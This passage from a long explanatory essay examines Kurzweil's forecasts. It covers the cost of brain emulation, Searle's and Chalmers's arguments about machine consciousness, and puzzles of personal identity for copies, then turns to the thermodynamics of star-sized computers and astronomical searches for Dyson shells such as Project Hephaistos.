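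Training can supply some of the missing values. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown connection strengths until the model could detect motion. The model's neurons then responded much like those that other researchers had measured in real flies. The MICrONS researchers trained an AI on their recordings from mice, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new videos without needing the wiring map. The AI is useful for studying vision, but a system that imitates a brain's responses without copying its wiring may miss anything that didn't affect the recorded activity, such as a memory of last winter.

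Larger simulations have the same limitation. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons. They generated its wiring from typical values for many mice. A simulated human brain built this way might be scientifically valuable, but it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person.

### What a human brain would cost

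The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, or about 7 per cent of the world's annual output. The research organisation E11 Bio hopes to map a whole mouse brain for $100 million by labelling neurons so that software makes fewer mistakes. At that price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

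Photographing the slices is another obstacle. The MICrONS team took about half a year to photograph its cubic millimetre, using several microscopes in parallel. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so photographing one in ten years would take 60,000 such teams, or microscopes 60,000 times as fast. The images would fill nearly two zettabytes (two thousand billion billion bytes).

Computing power may be less of a problem. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain with simple firing neurons, like those in the fly model, would take about 10^18 operations per second, which the largest supercomputers now exceed. If the chemistry inside each neuron matters, their estimate rises to 10^22 or more. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough.

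Sandberg combined uncertainties like these in a 2014 calculation. Assuming emulation arrives at some point, he found an even chance that it would come before 2059 and a 10 per cent chance that it would come before 2040. Kurzweil expects it by the late 2030s. Since 2014, AI has advanced faster than most people expected, and it could take over most of the correcting that makes maps expensive. Even so, Kurzweil's date leaves little more than ten years to go from mapping a cubic millimetre to mapping a whole human brain, which is over a million times larger.

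### Searle on computing power and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle argued that even if all this worked and the emulation talked just as the person did, it might have no experiences at all. In an April 1999 review of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, he granted every prediction in it about the growth of computing, but said that more power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

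Searle's main charge was that Kurzweil confused simulating a process with reproducing it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a brain to be conscious. He also imagined a man who knows nothing about chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him symbols, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. They think they are playing a good chess player, but the man doesn't know it's a game. Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding, whether a man or a computer follows it.

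Kurzweil expected people to accept machines as conscious because the machines would claim to be. Searle answered that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". His answer was good in 1999 and is even better now, because AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing about inner life.

Searle's comparison with digestion is less convincing. Simulating some processes does produce real results, since a simulated calculator gives real answers. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't settle that. Kurzweil replies to the locked-room argument that the man is only one part of the system, just as each neuron is only one part of Kurzweil, who understands English though none of his neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rule book, so that nothing is left outside him,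 and still not understand. Defenders of the machine reply that the man's memory would then support a second process of understanding to which he has no access, which sounds strange, but so does the idea that brain cells can enjoy music.

Searle admitted that he couldn't prove a computer isn't conscious. He thought artificial hardware could be conscious, but only if it reproduced whatever the brain does to cause consciousness, as an artificial heart reproduces pumping. He was right that a graph of calculations per dollar gives no evidence about whether a machine is conscious. Kurzweil's promise that people will survive as machines depends on whether machines can be conscious, though his forecasts of what machines will do don't.

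### Replacing neurons one at a time

Kurzweil's reply to Searle begins with devices people already have. A cochlear implant does part of the ear's work, and its user really hears. Kurzweil asks at what point consciousness would disappear if engineers kept replacing parts this way until none of the original brain remained.

David Chalmers developed a careful version of this argument in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same inputs, so the person says and does the same things. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one. If the final brain has no experiences, they either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. It seems arbitrary that so small a change would cause a sudden loss. If the experiences faded instead, someone whose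 sight was almost gone would sincerely report bright colours and notice nothing wrong, even though their reasoning was unimpaired. Chalmers found both possibilities so implausible that he expected the experiences to remain.

Searle answered in the same review, in The New York Review of Books, that Kurzweil had changed the subject. A cochlear implant acts on real nerves and does more than compute, but Kurzweil's book had claimed that only computation mattered. Searle's objection is correct but limited, because Chalmers's argument also covers chips that run programs, provided they send the right signals to their neighbours. Searle would have to say that experience fades while the person keeps insisting it hasn't. He accepted elsewhere that this could happen.

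The chips would also have to be very capable. In 2021, researchers in Jerusalem needed an artificial neural network with five to eight layers to imitate the firing of a single neuron from a rat's cortex, and that neuron wasn't learning or growing new connections.

The argument also doesn't cover every gradual change. It depends on each chip taking over the job of the neuron it replaces, whereas Kurzweil's merger mostly adds new machinery beside the brain. If the brain later died, the person's memories and character would continue only if the machine could already do everything the brain did to sustain them, which decades of slow growth in a data centre wouldn't guarantee.

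### The copy that leaves the original behind

Even if emulations are conscious, a copy of someone may not be the same person. Kurzweil himself gives the example of someone scanning his brain while he sleeps and building a perfect copy. If they told him the next morning that they no longer needed his old body, he would object. The copy may be a person with his memories, but he is still lying in bed, and the copy's survival doesn't help him.

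A scan that destroys the brain hides this problem without solving it. The copy is the same whether or not the original survives, so it's hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him. Kurzweil points out that gradual replacement is also puzzling, because it seems to preserve the person at every step but ends with the same arrangement of parts as the copy. Someone could even save the discarded neurons and reassemble them, leaving two candidates for the original person, one with his history and the other with his cells.

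Kurzweil's solution is to treat a person as a pattern that lasts while its material changes, like the shape of water rushing past a rock. Natural processes already replace most of the atoms in a brain over the years. That explains why new material needn't end a life, but it doesn't settle which of two identical patterns is the same person as the original. Searle asked whether a million copies of a man would all own his house, and which of them would be married to his wife. The copies can't all be the same person as the original, because they would then be the same person as one another, yet they would soon have different thoughts.

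In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that two copies can't both be the original, but denied that this matters much. He argued that people should care whether someone in the future will have their memories, intentions and character, connected in the right way to their own. If one such successor would be as good as ordinary survival, having two can't be as bad as death. On this view, if the man in bed dies, he loses only the hours since the scan, and his projects and affections continue.

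Many people who follow every step of Parfit's argument still wouldn't agree to die in the morning. Their reluctance may come from an instinct to protect their own bodies, which evolved when there were no copies, or it may be a sign that something is missing from the argument. No experiment could show which explanation is right, because the copy would wake up and report that the procedure had worked in either case. Companies already store chemically preserved brains for customers who hope that someone will scan them one day, and those customers had to decide without knowing which explanation is right.

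## Star-sized computers and the search for their heat

Kurzweil forecasts that 10^27 kilograms of the solar system's matter will be performing 10^69 calculations per second in 2100. A computer that large would need a star to power it, and all that power would end up as heat. Astronomers have been looking for such heat around other stars since the 1980s.

### Shells, planets and nested computers

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with structures that collect the light. These could be a swarm of separate collectors in orbit rather than the solid shell people often picture. Such a civilisation would find it hard to hide. As the astronomer Michael Garrett explains in *Slysh haloes* (2026), it could avoid giving off heat only by storing the energy or beaming it away, and it couldn't store a star's output for long. Chemical storage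 holds about one electronvolt per atom. Even if every atom in Jupiter stored that much, the Sun's output would use up the capacity in about twelve years.

A solid computer the size of a planet would easily overheat. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gives the temperature of a ball of radius r that produces P watts per cubic metre as

T = (rP / 3σ)^(1/4)

where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8, the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. He takes about 1,000 kelvin as the most that molecular machinery could stand. At that temperature a ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres could produce only a fiftieth of a watt per cubic metre. A human body produces more than 1,000.

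That is the size of Zeus, one of the computers Sandberg sketched, a nearly solid ball of diamond-like material that would weigh about 1.8 times as much as the Earth. Links between its processors fill more than 99.9 per cent of its volume. At ten atoms per bit, the rest could hold about 5 × 10^46 bits. But at room temperature its surface could radiate the heat of only 1.6 × 10^38 erasures per second, enough to erase each bit about once every ten years. Zeus would have to compute almost entirely without erasing bits, or use large external radiators, which Sandberg also considered.

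By the formula in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a message between two random points in Zeus would take 31 milliseconds on average, which is within the range of delays in a human brain. Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind thinking at normal speed could be no larger than about 30,000 kilometres. A computer around a star would be thousands of times wider, so it could hold many such minds, or one mind whose highest levels worked very slowly.

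The programmer Robert Bradbury thought planet-sized computers were the wrong design. He wrote in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that a computer the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. The figures for Zeus support him, since Zeus could shed only about a billionth of the Sun's output at room temperature.

His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. Darling, in *Matrioshka brain*, describes it as a set of nested Dyson shells made largely of computronium. The innermost shell is hot and powered by starlight, and each outer shell runs on waste heat from the one inside it. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, argued that nanotechnology made the design feasible and that old enough civilisations would inevitably build it.

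Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, suggest diamond, aluminium oxide or titanium carbide for the structure, since the last of these stays solid up to about 3,140 kelvin. Mirrors would concentrate each shell's heat on engines that generate electricity for the next shell. They think humanity might use all of the Sun's output between 3200 and 3500, more than a thousand years later than Kurzweil expects. Their dates deserve little weight, because with the same growth in nuclear power, their simulation reaches 2 × 10^17 watts in 2271 but the much smaller target of 10^16 watts only in about 2636.

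### What the Sun can pay for

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 300 kelvin, where erasing a bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, that pays for

3.8 × 10^26 / 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second

Nesting the shells doesn't raise this total. Suppose that power L flows out from a source at temperature T₀ to a shell at temperature T. An ideal engine can turn a share 1 − T/T₀ of it into work, and each erasure takes kT ln 2 of that work. The shell can therefore make

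(L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T₀)

erasures per second. The work itself ends up as heat, so the full power L flows on to the next shell, for which T takes the place of T₀. When the results for all the shells are added together, the intermediate temperatures cancel. Only the temperatures of the Sun's surface and the outermost shell remain. A shell at 1,200 kelvin inside one at 300 kelvin, for example, could make 2.6 × 10^46 erasures per second and the outer one 9.9 × 10^46. The sum is exactly what a single shell at 300 kelvin could do alone. What nesting provides is some computing close to the star, where the parts can exchange signals sooner.

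| Temperature of a complete shell | Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Time for light to cross | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 kelvin | 0.11 | Under 2 minutes | 2.6 × 10^46 |
| 300 kelvin | 1.7 | 29 minutes | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| 30 kelvin | 172 | 2 days | 1.3 × 10^48 |
| 10 kelvin | 1,554 | 18 days | 4 × 10^48 |

To reach Kurzweil's 10^69 calculations per second at 300 kelvin, the computer could therefore erase only about one bit in every 10^22 operations. This limit is stricter than the one for a single kilogram of rock on 100 watts, because sunlight shared among 10^27 kilograms provides only 0.4 watts per kilogram. Each error takes about 80 bits to locate and correct, so the computer can make at most one error in 6 × 10^23 operations. On this much power, slow reversible circuits like those considered for the rock would reach about 10^56 operations per second, a factor of 10^13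 below Kurzweil's figure.

Even without better chips, though, a star could power far more computing than humanity's brains perform. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that AI hardware performs 10^12 operations per joule in practice, so the Sun's output would power 3.8 × 10^38 operations per second. By Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, that is nearly four trillion times the capacity of all living people combined. Sharma calls any scenario that uses more than a single planet's energy a thought experiment.

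### Why the computers might run cold

The table shows the main reason for running cold, which is that a joule pays for thirty times as many erasures at 10 kelvin as at 300. As with a memory cooled on Earth, a refrigerator can't deliver this saving. To move heat Q from a machine at temperature T to surroundings at a higher temperature Tₛ, even a perfect refrigerator needs work of at least

W = Q(Tₛ − T)/T

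Keeping a machine at 10 kelvin in a room at 300 kelvin takes at least 29 joules of work for each joule of heat removed. Far from a star, the surroundings are cold without refrigeration. Garrett calculates that an object warmed only by the Sun settles at 28 kelvin at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and at 12 kelvin at 550 times. Superconductors would also work there without added cooling.

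The drawback is that colder computers need more surface to shed their heat, because a surface at temperature T radiates in proportion to T⁴. For the same power, dropping from 300 kelvin to 12 allows 25 times as many erasures but requires 390,000 times as much radiating surface. Garrett assumes a film that weighs 5 grams per square metre, about as light as the best solar sails. Enough film to radiate the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin would weigh about twice as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid. At 12 kelvin, the film alone, without any computers, would weigh 0.4 times as much as Jupiter.

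Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, concluded from this scaling in 2023 that waste heat would probably be warm, because doubling the output of a complete shell takes sixteen times the mass. Garrett replies that a long-lived civilisation might run short of energy before material. Neither can know which shortage would come first, so a thorough search has to cover both warm and cooler waste heat.

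Sandberg found an optimum at 6 kelvin, for a shell about 4,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. He assumed that the shell draws its power from the temperature difference between itself and space, so a colder shell gets less power. He printed a rate of 1.2 × 10^50 erasures per second for this shell, but his formula gives about 3.5 × 10^48. He considered the shell far too large to be practical.

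### Searching for warm shells

Astronomers look for stars that give off more infrared light than expected. The IRAS satellite, which surveyed the sky in 1983, could have detected a complete shell around a Sun-like star up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with a million such stars. Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) reports that the physicist Richard Carrigan found seventeen candidates in the IRAS data. None has proved convincing.

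The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its first results, from more than 100 million stars, showed that in the best case at most about one star in 100,000 has a partial shell. That would still allow a million in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then examined five million stars within about 1,000 light years one by one. To compare with these stars, they made 220,745 models of how 265 ordinary stars would look if shells at 100 to 700 kelvin blocked at least a tenth of their light and re-emitted the energy as infrared.

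About 320,000 of the stars had clean detections at the two longest wavelengths of WISE, an American infrared space telescope, and about 11,000 of those matched a model. Suazo and colleagues trained a neural network to reject stars in clouds of dust, then inspected the remaining images by eye. This left seven candidates, all small red stars.

Distant galaxies behind the stars now look like the explanation. At these wavelengths, WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Tongtian Ren and colleagues reported in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) that three of the seven stars had radio sources within 5 arcseconds. Sharper radio images then showed that one of these sources was the core of a distant galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues added three new candidates in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential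 Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026). They found strong signs of contamination in two more stars, weaker signs in three, and no obvious contamination in four.

The James Webb Space Telescope has since settled two of those four. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A shell producing the infrared light would have looked less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide. The light from one of the galaxies set out more than seven billion years ago. Two candidates, labelled F and I, have no identified contaminant. The lack of one is weak evidence for shells, because the same checks of older data had found no clear problem with the two stars that Webb later explained.

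Zackrisson and colleagues also worked out why the 2024 estimate of contamination was too low. About 12 in a million stars have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The 2024 study applied this rate only to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE detected at long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But some faint stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. That is an overestimate, because other steps would have rejected most of them, but it shows that seven chance alignments shouldn't have been surprising.

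Whole galaxies are easier to judge. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 of them with WISE and found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Garrett then compared the infrared and radio brightness of 93 of the most extreme galaxies, and nearly all of those he could test had the ratio expected from ordinary star formation. If civilisations usually filled their galaxies with computers at a few hundred kelvin, this search should have found some of these galaxies.

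### Searching for cold ones

None of these searches would have detected a computer at 12 kelvin. Garrett proposes looking for Slysh haloes, named after Vyacheslav Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient shells would be cold. A halo is a thin swarm of computers far out in a planetary system, around a star that still shines normally. A cold halo can still be bright, because it must radiate all the energy it uses, at wavelengths of up to about a millimetre. Existing surveys of dust around nearby stars could in principle reveal a halo 33 light years away that used less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The film making up such a halo would weigh about a fifth as much as Ceres.

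A halo is hard to tell from natural dust. Garrett expects a solid radiator to have a different spectrum from dust grains, and he expects no emission from the gas that accompanies cold clouds. A halo would also move across the sky with its star, unlike a background galaxy. The Planck satellite's catalogues should already include any complete shells at 10 kelvin around Sun-like stars out to about 8,000 light years, but astronomers may have classified them as something else, which his team plans to check.

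Garrett sees plans for solar-powered data centres in orbit, such as Google's Project Suncatcher, as a possible first step towards such haloes. Their designers want steady sunlight and an easy way to radiate heat. They are not trying to erase bits with less energy, because present-day chips run so far above the Landauer limit that the lower limit in the cold outer solar system would barely help them.

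### What the silence may mean

The best evidence that nobody has filled our galaxy with computers is that the solar system is still intact. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in a million years. *The Search for Technosignatures* notes that this allows 4,500 crossings since the Earth formed, and that about 86 per cent of the galaxy's stars are older than the Sun. The astronomer Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded that we are alone. The review calls their argument flawed because people have barely searched even the solar system for probes. That is a good objection if visitors leave small machines behind, but nobody could overlook a planet that had been turned into computers.

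Kurzweil's view that we are probably the first advanced civilisation is close to Hart's conclusion. On Kurzweil's forecast, a civilisation goes from its first computers to saturating its planetary system within a few centuries, so even one slightly older than ours should already be visible. Smart's transcension hypothesis is a different explanation for why we see no others, which is that they moved into ever smaller and denser regions of space instead of spreading outward.

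Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that other civilisations may be waiting for the universe to cool. As it expands, its temperature is falling from 2.7 kelvin today towards a floor of around 10^-30 kelvin more than a trillion years from now. If the energy needed to erase a bit falls with it, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do about 10^30 times as much computing. They called this aestivation, the word for animals sleeping through a hot summer. One difficulty is that the stars keep burning in the meantime. The Sun alone turns four million tonnes of mass into light every second, and a civilisation trying to save energy would have good reason to stop that loss.

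In 2019, Robin Hanson, Jess Riedel and Charles Bennett, who had shown how to compute without erasure, found a deeper problem with the 2017 argument. It assumes that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation, but entropy can go into anything that isn't already as disordered as it could be, and the universe is full of such things. A blank memory is the simplest example. A computer can move an unwanted random bit into it and get a blank bit back, which uses up one blank bit of the memory whatever the temperature. Each such resource can absorb the same amount of entropy now as later, so waiting gains nothing. Garrett adds that even a sleeping civilisation would need to keep some machines running to guard and maintain it.

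A sceptic can explain the silence by saying that nobody can build such computers, which requires no guess about anyone's motives. The silence is stronger evidence for this if more civilisations have had the chance to build them. Suppose that ten older civilisations in this galaxy had reached our level, and that each had an even chance of filling the galaxy with them if that were possible. The chance that none did would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, whereas silence would be certain if the task were impossible, so the sceptic's case would be very strong. If there were no other civilisations, we would see the same sky whether or not the task was possible. Kurzweil therefore has a reason to hope that the ordinary search for radio signals finds nothing, because a message from a civilisation a million years older than ours, living around an untouched star, would be strong evidence against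 his last epoch.
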